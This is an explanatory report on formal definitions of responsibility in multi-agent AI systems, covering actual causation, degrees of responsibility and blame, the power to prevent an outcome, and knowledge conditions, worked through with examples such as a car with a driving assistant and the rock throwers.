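# Causal, strategic and normative responsibility in multi-agent AI systems

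## The question and its basic terms

When several agents act and the result is bad, people want to know who was responsible. Researchers in multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies groups of interacting programs, robots and people, formally describe the agents, what each could do and what each did, and then define when an agent is responsible for the result. Most of their definitions use one or more of three conditions: the agent caused the outcome, the agent could have prevented it, or the agent breached a norm. An agent can easily meet one of these conditions without meeting another.

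The running example in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) is a car that a human driver and an automatic driving assistant control together. When an obstacle detector registers something on the road, it signals the assistant, which brakes. The driver can take full control at any time. If there is an obstacle ahead but the detector fails, the assistant gets no signal and does not brake. If the driver is distracted and does not brake either, the car crashes. In the paper's main case, the detector works and there is no collision. The crash occurs in the paper's model when the detector is switched off.

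On the simplest test, all three caused the crash. The assistant would have braked if it had received a signal, and the car would have stopped if either the assistant or the driver had braked.

The driver could have prevented it, whatever the two machines did. The detector could not stop the car by itself, because its signal helps only if the assistant responds. The assistant could brake but had no way to distinguish this stretch of road from an empty one.

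The story contains no rules, so we cannot tell from it who broke a duty. If traffic law requires the driver to watch the road, the driver breached that duty. If somebody had a duty to test the detector, it was probably the manufacturer, who does not appear in the story. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026) makes the same point about deliveries. A road closure may cause a late delivery, but the carrier's responsibility depends on whether the contract excuses such events, whether there is valid evidence of the closure, and whether the carrier could still have met its other obligations.

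Something close to the car story happened in March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving cars struck and killed a pedestrian. According to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), the driving system had been in full control for 19 minutes. It registered a vehicle ahead, 5.6 seconds away, but did not alert the test driver, Rafaela Vasquez. When it concluded that she should take over, impact was less than a second away. An official report named Vasquez's distraction by a phone as the probable cause, and prosecutors indicted only her. Vasquez and Uber also disagree about the norm. Vasquez says her job required her to monitor a chat channel continuously, and Uber says she had to do so only when she was not driving. *What's my role?* (2024) traces the late warning to problems in Uber's risk assessment and adds that the company did not monitor whether its safety driver was paying attention.

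### Agents, coalitions, strategies and norms

An agent is anything that chooses between actions on the basis of what it observes. Whatever affects events without choosing, such as the obstacle or the weather, belongs to the environment. Kerkhove and colleagues count the detector and the assistant as agents alongside the driver. Meeting this minimal definition does not make a detector a fit object of punishment, and philosophers usually require more. *Causality and Responsibility in Multi-agent Systems* (Dastani, 2025) summarises the account in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) as requiring a responsible agent to be autonomous, act intentionally and be able to tell right from wrong.

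The outcome is the state of affairs for which someone is assigning responsibility, usually a harmful one. Its wording matters because "the car crashes" and "the car crashes at full speed" are different outcomes, which different agents may have been able to prevent.

A coalition is any set of one or more agents considered together. Its members need not have agreed on anything or even know of each other. The driver and the detector form a coalition when an analyst considers what the two could have achieved jointly.

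A strategy is a rule that tells an agent what to do in every situation it may face. "Brake on a signal, otherwise drive on" is a strategy for the assistant. A strategy also covers situations that never arise, which is useful because the claim that an agent could have prevented something is about what would have happened under other strategies. The assistant cannot distinguish an empty road from a road with an undetected obstacle, so any strategy it can follow prescribes the same action for both. A strategy that prescribes the same action in situations the agent cannot distinguish is called uniform. Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, hold that a realistic model of ability under imperfect information must allow only uniform strategies.

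A norm is a duty, a permission or a standard of conduct. Norms may come from law, a contract, an organisation's rules or morality, and a description of who did what is not enough to identify them.

### Before and after the event

Backward responsibility is judged after an event and concerns the course of events that occurred, while forward responsibility is judged beforehand and concerns all the courses that events could take. Yazdanpanah and colleagues distinguish a group that was able to avoid a situation (backward) from one that is able to avoid it (forward). Designers need forward responsibility to check, for example, that the agents who receive a task have the means to carry it out. Backward responsibility can help justify liability or a sanction.

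Responsibility judged before an event can differ from responsibility judged afterwards, even for the same people. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) describes a road accident with three victims and four bystanders who arrive one after another, each able to help one victim. Beforehand, no bystander alone can ensure that nobody dies, but any three together can, so all four are equally responsible. Now suppose that the first and third help, the others walk past, and a victim dies. Looking back, the fourth bystander is in a special position. When they arrived, one victim was still without help and no one else was coming, so they knew that they alone could prevent the death.

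"Forward-looking responsibility" also has an older meaning. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) reports its use for an agent's obligation to perform a task, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly calls the responsibilities attached to a role "prospective". A lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers in this sense even when nobody gets into trouble. This obligation is a duty that belongs with the norms and does not follow from the lifeguard's ability to swim.

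### Responsibility, blame, liability and accountability

The everyday word "responsibility" covers much more. Vincent (2011), in *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, distinguishes six concepts and traces several common disputes to confusion between them. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2011) illustrates some of the six with a ship's captain, whose role makes them responsible for the crew's well-being. The captain may also be responsible for the ship's sinking, in the sense of having to answer for it. A storm is responsible for a flood only in the sense that it caused the flood. The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Michael Davis each list nine senses, as Cranefield and Oren note, and the lists differ.

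Three senses of responsibility matter most for the formal work: responsibility as cause, as capacity and as duty. Baier and colleagues link two of their definitions to van de Poel's responsibility-as-cause and responsibility-as-capacity. The second match is rather loose. Capacity-responsibility often means the basic mental conditions for holding a person responsible at all, and *Turning the tide or surfing the wave?* explains it this way. Baier and colleagues mean the power to avoid a particular outcome, given what one knew at the time. For example, a sane adult who watches an accident from behind a locked door meets the mental conditions but has no power to prevent the accident.

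An agent who caused harm is not necessarily to blame, because blame presupposes some fault and the agent may have an excuse, such as ignorance or compulsion. Liability is exposure to a sanction or to a demand for compensation, and it can fall on someone whom nobody blames, as when a manufacturer pays for a defect that no reasonable test would have found. Accountability is being answerable for one's conduct to another party who may demand an account of it, with explanation, sanction or repair to follow. In an example from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, repeated by Cranefield and Oren, a person who leaves a bus seat empty between two strangers may be responsible for their eventual marriage, but nobody will call that person to account for it.

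### What changes when there are several agents

With a single agent, the three conditions often coincide. With several, the first difficulty is the problem of many hands. Braham and van Hees credit the name to Dennis Thompson's 1980 work. *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, by van de Poel and his co-authors, defines it, as quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, as a situation in which one can reasonably hold the collective morally responsible for an outcome but none of its members. Its formal counterpart is the responsibility gap, in which a bad outcome occurs and no individual agent meets the definition of responsibility. Whether there is a gap therefore depends on the definition as well as the facts, and a weaker condition for responsibility may close it.

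Backup causes are another difficulty. Dastani retells an old legal puzzle about a traveller with two enemies. One poisons the water in the traveller's canteen. The other later empties the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst in the desert. Either act alone would have killed the traveller, so each enemy can truthfully say that the traveller would have died anyway. Yet the traveller would have lived if both had held back.

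Agents also often choose without knowing what the others are choosing. Yazdanpanah and colleagues imagine four community leaders who visit a king. Two carry pills with 1 and 3 grams of poison, and the other two carry pills with 3 and 5 grams of an antidote. Each gram of antidote cancels a gram of poison, but 4 uncancelled grams of either substance kill. All four leaders secretly drop their pills into the king's wine. The 4 grams of poison cancel 4 of the 8 grams of antidote, and the remaining 4 grams of antidote kill the king.

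If the leader with the 3-gram antidote pill had been the only one to hold back, 1 gram of surplus antidote would have remained and the king would have lived. But the leader could not know that. If the other antidote pill had also stayed out of the wine, holding back would have left 4 grams of poison and killed the king. So the leader had an action that would have saved the king, given what the others did, but no action that was sure to save him. Much of the disagreement between formal accounts is about which of these two facts should count.

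### The same words for different things

These terms have no settled meaning in the literature. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance (2026), in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, warn in a footnote that other authors, including Vincent, use "causal responsibility" for what they themselves call strategic responsibility. Mu and Oren (2026), in *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, also use "causal responsibility" for types of responsibility within a logic of strategic ability. The meaning of "counterfactual" varies too, for example between *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) and Mu and Najib's *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

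| Label in the source | Source | Condition behind the label | Term used from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| causal backward responsibility | Baier and colleagues | a different strategy would have avoided the outcome while the others kept to theirs | prevention with others fixed |
| strategic backward responsibility | Baier and colleagues | at some point the coalition had, given its knowledge, a strategy that would have avoided the outcome whatever the others did | guaranteed prevention |
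| counterfactual responsibility | *Higher-Order Responsibility* | the agent could have acted otherwise and so ruled out the outcome | guaranteed prevention |
| backward counterfactual responsibility | Mu and Najib | the agent's strategy was a necessary part of a set of strategies sufficient for the outcome | a causal component |
| causal responsibility | Mu and Oren | several notions expressed in a logic of strategic ability | a strategic component |

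Strategic and causal responsibility are easy to confuse. To say that an agent could have avoided an outcome with a different strategy, given the others' strategies, is to say what the agent could have done, but it is also close to the simplest definition of a cause. Some of the disagreement is real, though. Karimian and colleagues hold that doing nothing is never an actual cause, so a doctor's absence can make the doctor strategically responsible for a patient's death but does not cause it. In Kerkhove and colleagues' model, an omission such as failing to brake can be a cause, just as an action can.

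In this report, the causal component of a definition of responsibility is the condition that the agent's conduct contributed to the outcome. The strategic component is the condition that the agent could have prevented the outcome. The stronger version, guaranteed prevention, requires that the agent had a strategy that avoids the outcome whatever the other agents do. The weaker version, prevention with others fixed, requires only that a different strategy would have avoided the outcome given the strategies the others actually followed. The normative component is the part that depends on duties, permissions or standards of conduct. An agent has active responsibility if it made the outcome unavoidable, and passive responsibility if it let the outcome happen when it could have prevented it.

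### Where the formal work came from

The causal line began in 2004, when Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern defined degrees of responsibility using structural causal models, which are sets of variables with equations that specify how each depends on the others. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* motivates this approach with a vote by a committee of eleven. Everyone who votes for the winner is responsible for the victory, but each seems more responsible if the vote is 6–5, when every winning vote is decisive, than if it is 11–0. The strategic line has roots in philosophical logics of action from the 1990s. In 2013 Nils Bulling and Mehdi Dastani defined a coalition's responsibility by what it has the power to bring about. In 2019 Yazdanpanah and colleagues extended this line to account for agents' limited knowledge and added a numerical way to divide responsibility within a group.

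Since 2021, researchers have increasingly brought these ideas together. Baier and colleagues defined causal and strategic responsibility in a single game model and deliberately left out norms. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, combined a causal condition with an epistemic condition that the agent should have been aware of the action's possible moral consequences. Kerkhove and colleagues showed in 2025 how to turn a causal model into a game, which lets researchers compare causes and strategies directly. Karimian and colleagues proved in 2026 that the causal, strategic and combined notions they define differ in which agents they make responsible.

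## Having caused the outcome

Whether an agent caused an outcome depends partly on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A structural causal model contains this information in its equations. Some of its variables, called exogenous, get their values from outside the model, and a particular choice of these values is called a context. Researchers mostly use models without feedback loops, in which the context and the equations together determine the values of all the other variables.

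In the model that Kerkhove and colleagues give for the car, the context settles whether there is an obstacle and whether the driver is paying attention. The other equations amount to this:

- The detector sends a signal if there is an obstacle.
- The driver keeps driving unless there is an obstacle and they are paying attention.
- The assistant keeps driving if the driver does and there is no signal.
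- The car crashes if there is an obstacle and both the driver and the assistant keep driving.

With an obstacle ahead and a distracted driver, the detector sends its signal, the assistant brakes and there is no crash.

An intervention forces a variable to take a chosen value by replacing that variable's equation with the value and leaving the other equations unchanged. Switching off the detector replaces its equation with "no signal". The assistant and the distracted driver then both keep driving, and the car crashes. The equations work in one direction only, like assignments in a computer program, so forcing the assistant to keep driving causes a crash but does not stop the detector from signalling.

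Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) argue in *Graded Causation and Defaults* that defining causes with a model that already contains causal information is not circular, because the model's equations describe only what would happen under various interventions. Which event caused the outcome in a particular course of events is a separate question, and people who agree on every equation can still disagree about the answer.

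### The but-for test and the rock throwers

An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if both occurred and changing that event alone would have prevented the outcome. The driver, the assistant and the detector all passed this simple test when the car crashed.

The but-for test fails when there is a backup. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, uses a standard example from philosophy in which Suzy and Billy, who both have perfect aim, each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If either of them had not thrown, the other's rock would still have shattered the bottle, so neither throw is a but-for cause. Yet nearly everyone would say that Suzy's throw broke the bottle.

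Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's original solution, in *Causes and Explanations*, was to apply the but-for test under changed circumstances. If we suppose that Billy did not throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause. But if we suppose instead that Suzy did not throw, the outcome depends on Billy's throw. Halpern and Pearl therefore added a condition to exclude Billy's throw, but it let in other unwanted causes. In one counterexample, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with another gun. The original definition counted A's loading of B's gun as a cause of the death. Halpern and Pearl tightened the condition in 2005, and Halpern replaced it with a simpler rule in 2015.

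### Halpern's modified definition

Under the 2015 rule, the only permitted change of circumstances is to freeze some variables at the values they actually had. Take a model with a given context, an outcome, and a set of variables X with actual values x. Then X = x is an actual cause of the outcome if three conditions hold:

- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.
- **AC2.** There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, such that the outcome does not occur if X is set to x′ while the variables in W keep their actual values.
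- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Halpern notes that without it, if dropping a lit cigarette causes a fire, then so does dropping it and sneezing. When X contains several events, each is "part of a cause". When W is empty, X is a but-for cause.

A model of the rock throwers could instead have just three variables: whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws, and whether the bottle shatters, which it does if either throws. Changing Suzy's throw while holding Billy's at its actual value does not save the bottle, because his rock then breaks it. Only changing both throws saves it, so the two throws together are the cause and each is part of it. The two throws have the same status in this model because it leaves out that Suzy's rock got there first.

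Halpern and Pearl therefore add two variables, "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's rock hits", with these equations:

- Suzy's rock hits if Suzy throws.
- Billy's rock hits if Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit.
- The bottle shatters if either rock hits.

Suzy and Billy both actually throw, Suzy's rock hits, Billy's does not, and the bottle shatters, so AC1 holds for Suzy's throw. To test AC2, we hold "Billy's rock hits" fixed at its actual value, false, and intervene so that Suzy does not throw. Her rock then does not hit, and neither does Billy's, even though he still throws, because that variable is fixed. The bottle stays whole, so AC2 holds. AC3 holds because Suzy's throw is a single event. Her throw is therefore an actual cause of the bottle shattering.

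Billy's throw also satisfies AC1. But if Billy does not throw, Suzy's rock still hits the bottle, whichever variables are frozen. Preventing that would require holding "Suzy's rock hits" at no, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) points out that this is not allowed because its actual value is yes. Changing both throws saves the bottle, but that pair fails AC3 because Suzy's throw is enough by itself. Billy's throw is therefore neither a cause nor part of one.

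The traveller with two enemies works the same way. If we add a variable for whether the traveller drinks poison, freeze it at "no", and undo the emptying of the canteen, the traveller survives. So the enemy who emptied the canteen caused the death, and the poisoner did not.

The definition also distinguishes ways that agents can contribute to the same harm. In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill the fish, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 50, either company's waste would have been enough, so the two together are the cause and each is part of it. If it takes 80, only A is a cause, since the fish would have died whatever B did. Halpern is unsure about this last verdict, because the law would typically treat B as a contributor too.

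### How much depends on the model

The rock throwers show that adding a variable can change the verdict, but such additions are not always as harmless as that one. Halpern discusses an engineer who flips a switch at a fork, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If one variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause of its arrival. If "took the left track" and "took the right track" are separate variables, the flip is a cause, because one can hold "took the left track" at no while undoing the flip, and then the train takes neither track and never arrives. Halpern proposes disregarding that scenario as abnormal.

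*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011) concludes that judgements of actual causation are partly subjective, because they depend on the modeller's choice of variables. But Halpern and Hitchcock hold that once someone has chosen suitable variables, there should be an objective fact about which equations are correct. In a dispute about responsibility, two investigators can still apply the same definition to the same accident and name different causes if they choose different variables.

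There is also no agreed definition of causing an outcome. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), a universal definition has proved elusive, although Halpern and Pearl's work remains the most influential. In *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026), Beckers counts seven definitions from one pair of philosophers, Andreas and Günther. Karimian and colleagues have added another for games in which several agents can move at once.

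### Degrees of responsibility

An act either is or isn't a cause of an outcome, but people often think that one cause bears more responsibility than another. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines an act's degree of responsibility as 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the agent's act. An act that is not a cause has degree 0.

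When all eleven members of the committee vote for the winner, one voter's switch would not change the result. But if five others had voted for the opponent, the result would have been 6–5, and that switch would have reversed it. So k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote is 6–5, any one of the six who voted for the winner could have reversed the result by switching, so for them k is 0 and the degree is 1. The five who voted for the loser have degree 0. In a vote of 1,001 to 0, each voter's degree is 1/501.

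Chockler and Halpern based this formula on the original definition of cause. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) uses a version adapted to the modified definition. In that version, the degree is 1 divided by the smallest number of variables that one has to change or freeze, counting the agent's own. In the 11–0 vote, any six votes together form a cause, so each voter again has a degree of 1/6.

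For the rock throwers, the two versions can give different numbers:

| Variables in the model | Definition of cause | Suzy | Billy |
|---|---|---|---|
| throws only | original | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| throws and hits | original | 1 | 0 |
| throws and hits, but Billy may not miss an intact bottle | original | 1/2 | 0 |
| throws and hits | modified | 1/2 | 0 |

Suzy gets 1 in the second row because keeping "Billy's rock hits" at its actual value does not count as a change, so k is 0. In the last row the frozen variable does count, so there are two variables in all and she gets 1/2. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) also gives her 1/2 under the modified definition. The numbers are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model and version produced them.

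Degrees of responsibility also do not behave like shares of a fixed total. The winning voters' degrees add up to 6 in the 6–5 vote and to 11/6 in the 11–0 vote. The sole voter in a 1–0 election has degree 1, and so does each winning voter in a 100–99 election, although those hundred voters may feel that they share the responsibility. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

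The size of a contribution does not matter either. Chockler and Halpern imagine a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. They put each person's degree of responsibility at 1/2, but their formula gives both people 1, since the porch would have held if either load had been missing. They suggest dividing the weight of the agent's contribution by that weight plus the weight of the other changes needed. No other changes are needed here, so both people still get 1.

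Baier and colleagues object that the formula depends only on the smallest group through which an agent could have made a difference. Suppose that players 1 and 3 could have prevented an outcome together, and so could players 2 and 3, but no other pair and no single player could. The formula gives all three 1/2, even though player 3 is indispensable. Baier and colleagues prefer the Shapley value, which averages over all groups.

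### Blame and what the agent believed

The degree of responsibility is defined for cases where all the facts are known, but an agent about to act is usually uncertain about some of them. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the agent's expected degree of responsibility, given its beliefs before it acts. This is the sum, over the situations the agent considers possible, of its degree of responsibility in each situation multiplied by the probability it assigns to that situation.

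Suppose Suzy considers four situations equally likely before she throws. If the bottle is already broken, her degree of responsibility is 0. If Billy's rock hits at the same moment as hers, it is 1/2. If her rock hits first, it is 1 under the original definition, and if Billy doesn't throw, it is also 1. Her degree of blame is the average of these, (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4, or 5/8.

An agent can be fully responsible for an outcome and have no blame for it. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that exactly one rifle holds a live bullet but not which one. The marksman who fires the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1, and the others have 0. If each thinks the ten rifles are equally likely to be loaded, each has degree of blame 1/10. A marksman who fires the live bullet but was certain it was a blank has degree of blame 0.

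This seems too lenient towards careless agents. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The patient dies of the side effects. Given what the doctor believed, the degree of blame is 0. But a lawyer might argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. Under the beliefs the doctor should have had, the degree of blame is high. The formula works with either set of beliefs, and choosing between them requires a standard of care from outside the model.

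One can also calculate blame using the information available after the event. In an example that Chockler and Halpern take from Glenn Shafer, spraying a cornfield raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs the neighbour $300. Beforehand, the expected cost of spraying is $30. If the neighbour catches a cold, the chance that the spray caused it is one in three, so the degree of blame is 1/3 and the damages are $100.

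### Failed team plans

Alechina and colleagues apply these definitions to teams that have agreed on a plan. A plan consists of tasks, an agent for each task, and an order for the tasks. A task may have preconditions that earlier tasks must establish. In the causal model, an agent performs a task if its preconditions hold and the agent intends to do it. The plan succeeds if the tasks establish its goal. When a plan fails, the causes of interest are cases where an agent did not intend to do an assigned task.

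Because one agent may have several tasks, Alechina and colleagues adjust the degree of responsibility. If a cause involves k changed or frozen variables in total and the agent controls m of the changed ones, the agent's degree is m/k. If there are several possible causes, the agent's degree is the highest m/k among them.

In one example, a road upgrade requires one contractor to lay cables and then another to surface the road. If the first lays the cables and the second never turns up, the second has a degree of responsibility of 1. In a variant, the second contractor also has a task that must be done before the cables are laid, and nobody does any of the three tasks. The second contractor evidently failed to do the first and last tasks. The first contractor never had the chance to lay the cables, so we cannot observe whether they would have done it.

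If the first contractor was willing to do their task, the second contractor's two omissions caused the failure, and the first contractor's degree of responsibility is 0. If the first contractor was unwilling, all three omissions together are the cause, and the degrees are 1/3 for the first contractor and 2/3 for the second. An agent's degree of blame is their expected degree of responsibility, so if there is an even chance that the first contractor was unwilling, their degree of blame is 1/6. Alechina and colleagues suggest assuming that agents intended to do their tasks unless there is evidence to the contrary, which would reduce the first contractor's blame to 0.

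These models are also easier to compute with. In general, determining whether an event is part of a cause is complete for a class thought to lie above NP. In a team plan, an agent doing its task never makes another task impossible in the equations, so checking whether a given set of omissions is a cause takes polynomial time. Finding an agent's degree of responsibility also takes polynomial time if there is only one way to establish each task's preconditions, but it is NP-complete for plans that can include backups, which make them more robust.

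The model assumes that agents can do their assigned tasks whenever the preconditions hold, so a contractor whose equipment had broken down would be responsible in the same way as one who stayed at home.

### Objections from game theory

Baier and colleagues reject the step that singled out Suzy. In the imagined case that makes her throw a cause, Billy throws at an intact bottle and his rock does not hit it. "Billy's rock hits" is a variable in the model but not anyone's action, and Baier and colleagues want to judge agents only by comparing what they did with what they and other agents could have done. Chockler and Halpern had already noticed that this case might be unreasonable, since it contradicts the assumption that Billy's aim is perfect. The original definition can avoid the case by supposing that Billy does not throw, but the modified definition cannot, because it requires his throw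 to keep its actual value.

If one considers only the agents' choices, Suzy and Billy are in the same position. Neither could have saved the bottle alone, given the other's throw, but together they could have. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) reports that Billy's degree of responsibility is 0 for Chockler and Halpern, while the game-theoretic account gives both throwers 1/2. Baier and colleagues find the equal division more plausible and support it with the example of two assassins who shoot a person simultaneously, neither knowing about the other. They would hold both assassins responsible, although the laws of physics determine whose bullet arrives first.

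Defenders of the causal definition can reply that it was never meant to settle who is responsible in that sense. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, which they consider necessary for moral questions. They also expect that a court would probably hold Billy partly responsible for the bottle, despite his degree of 0. Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015), in *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, use the film *Flight* to make a similar distinction. A pilot breaks the rules by drinking and taking cocaine before a flight, but the plane goes into a dive because maintenance staff had not replaced a faulty part. Datta and colleagues suggest that the pilot might lose their licence, while those who caused a fatal crash might go to prison.

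This is a good reply to the assassins example, because we can say that only one bullet killed the victim and still condemn both people who fired. But if responsibility for the death requires having caused it, the slower assassin is responsible only for an attempt. Anyone who thinks that both are equally responsible for the death needs a weaker causal component, such as having performed one of a set of acts that was enough to cause the death.

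The reply does not help with the antidote example, where the dispute is about causation itself. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee. An assassin, who wants to make the bodyguard look good, adds poison only because the antidote is already there. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Under all three versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition, the antidote caused the survival, because if we hold the poison at its actual value and remove the antidote, the victim dies. Yet the assassin would not have added the poison without the antidote, so the victim was never in danger.

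Baier and colleagues avoid this result because they hold the assassin's strategy fixed instead of the assassin's action. The strategy is to add poison only if the antidote is there. If the bodyguard adds no antidote, the assassin adds no poison and the victim survives anyway, so no individual is responsible for the survival. If the assassin would have added the poison regardless, the bodyguard is responsible under both accounts.

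Halpern agrees that it is unreasonable to call the antidote a cause here. He proposes ranking possible situations by how normal they are and ignoring those less normal than what actually happened. A situation in which the assassin adds poison without the antidote contradicts the story, so it should not count. He applies the same approach to a related example, in which the assassin has a change of heart and adds no poison. Under the modified definition, the antidote and the assassin's restraint are together a cause of the survival, but a suitable ranking removes this verdict too. The ranking fixes both examples, but it has to be specified in addition to the equations.

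### Can doing nothing be a cause?

In the team plans, every cause is something that an agent failed to do. Philosophers disagree about whether omissions can be causes at all. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a homeowner who goes on holiday in hot weather. The neighbour does not water the flowers, and they die. The flowers would have survived if the weather had been cool or if the neighbour had watered them, so the hot weather and the neighbour's omission are both but-for causes. Halpern and Hitchcock find four views of the omission in the literature:

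- Helen Beebee and Michael Moore argue that omissions are never causes.
- David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer argue that they are genuine causes in cases like this.
- Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give them a secondary causal status.
- Sarah McGrath argues that it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers.

All four can accept the same equations. Halpern and Hitchcock represent their disagreement as being about which situations are normal. To show that the omission was a cause, one has to consider the situation in which the weather is hot and the neighbour waters the flowers. If doing something is always less normal than doing nothing, that situation does not count and the omission is not a cause. The omission is a cause if watering is at least as normal as not watering, though it may be a lesser one if cool weather would have been more normal still. On McGrath's view, a promise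 to water the flowers can make watering the normal thing to do, so a norm affects whether the omission is a cause.

Each view has difficulties. If omissions are always causes, then every other neighbour who could have watered the flowers also caused their death. If they never are, we need to tell omissions from actions, which is not always easy. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether an action hero who survives poison gas by holding their breath is doing something or just not breathing.

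The equations do not distinguish actions from omissions. In Kerkhove and colleagues' model of the car, the driver's variable is 1 if they keep driving and 0 if they brake, so failing to brake looks like an action. Swapping the values would make it look like an omission without changing any causal verdict. The verdicts do depend on which agents have variables. Alechina and colleagues include a variable for an agent's intention only where the plan gives that agent a task. A passing road crew that could have surfaced the road therefore cannot be a cause of the delay, because it is not in the model, but the contractor who agreed to do the work can.

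## Having been able to prevent the outcome

A contractor whose equipment has broken down can fairly say that they could not have surfaced the road. This excuse relies on the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) mentions everyday versions of the excuse, such as "I couldn't help it" and "I had no choice", and reports broad support for the principle.

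Definitions of responsibility that rely on strategies usually start from this principle. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) and *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) both call it "Frankfurt's principle of alternative possibilities", but the philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated it in order to reject it, in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility* (1969). Naumov and Tao (2018) are more careful in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*. They credit Frankfurt only with acknowledging how dominant the principle had been, and add that he discusses its limitations. His counterexamples are also a problem for the formal definitions, but the reason is easier to see once we have those definitions.

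### The power to prevent

Naumov and Tao call a coalition blamable for an outcome if the outcome occurred and the coalition had a strategy to prevent it. They consider games in which all agents act once, at the same time, so a coalition's strategy is a choice of action for each member. Prevention must be guaranteed, meaning that the strategy avoids the outcome whatever the other agents do and whatever happens by chance.

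Their example is a 2018 shooting in California, in which a four-year-old boy accidentally shot and killed his two-year-old cousin. The police arrested the girl's grandfather for possessing a gun despite a felony conviction and for child endangerment. By possessing the gun, he made it certain that he was breaking the law. He did nothing that made the death certain, but he could have prevented it by keeping the gun in a safe place. In the model, he either hides the gun, and the girl lives, or leaves it exposed, and she may live or die. He is blamable for her death because she died and hiding the gun would have prevented it.

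Under the principle of alternative possibilities, being able to act otherwise is necessary for responsibility. Naumov and Tao treat the ability to prevent an outcome as sufficient too, provided the outcome occurs. Many people can meet this condition. The grandfather is the only agent in their model, but if the boy were an agent, he would also be blamable, because he could have prevented the death by not firing. Excluding him would require a further reason, such as his age or an adult's duty of care.

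Naumov and Tao also give a complete set of axioms for blame in these games, meaning that every general truth they can express about it follows from the axioms. Some of the axioms show how coarse the notion is. If a coalition is blamable, so is every coalition that contains it, so the grandfather and any bystander are blamable together. And if a coalition is blamable for an outcome in one course of events, it is blamable in every other one where the outcome occurs. Suppose two people can prevent a flood only by both closing their sluice gates. If there is a flood, the pair is blamable whether both left their gates open or only one did.

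### Knowing how

*Blameworthiness in Games with Imperfect Information* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) argues that an agent who had a strategy to prevent an outcome is blamable only if she also knew how to prevent it. In its example, a self-driving truck whose brakes have failed approaches an intersection where it should yield to a car. The car's driver sees the truck's flashing lights. She knows that either slowing down or speeding up will avoid a collision, but she cannot tell which because she does not know the truck's exact speed. She slows down and they collide, although speeding up would have saved her. Naumov and Tao think that a court would be unlikely to hold her responsible, and under their definition she is not blamable, because she did not know how to prevent the collision. A self-driving car that received the truck's speed by radio and still slowed down would be blamable.

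An agent that has a strategy may not know it has one, or may know this but not know what the strategy is. Suppose a hospital keeps a drug in a safe that has a four-digit code and allows only one attempt. A nurse who has never learned the code knows that one of the 10,000 possible codes will open the safe, but not which one, and so can't be relied on to get the drug to a patient who needs it.

Game models represent this kind of ignorance by specifying which states an agent cannot distinguish. Here there is one state for each possible code, and the nurse cannot tell them apart. The strategy "enter the correct code" would work in every state, but it is not uniform because it prescribes a different action in each one. The nurse's uniform strategies are "enter 0000", "enter 0001" and so on, each of which works in only one state.

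Uniformity alone does not rule out lucky guesses. If the code is 4711, "enter 4711" is a uniform strategy that would open the safe. To exclude such guesses, a definition must also require the strategy to work in every state the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one, as Naumov and Tao's does. Yazdanpanah and colleagues require a uniform strategy but consider only what would follow from the actual state. Under their definition, the driver who slowed down is responsible, because "speed up" is a uniform strategy and would have worked.

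For coalitions, Naumov and Tao pool the members' knowledge. If one nurse knows the first two digits and another knows the last two, the pair counts as knowing the code, even if they have never met. A coalition can therefore be blamable for something its members had no practical way to prevent.

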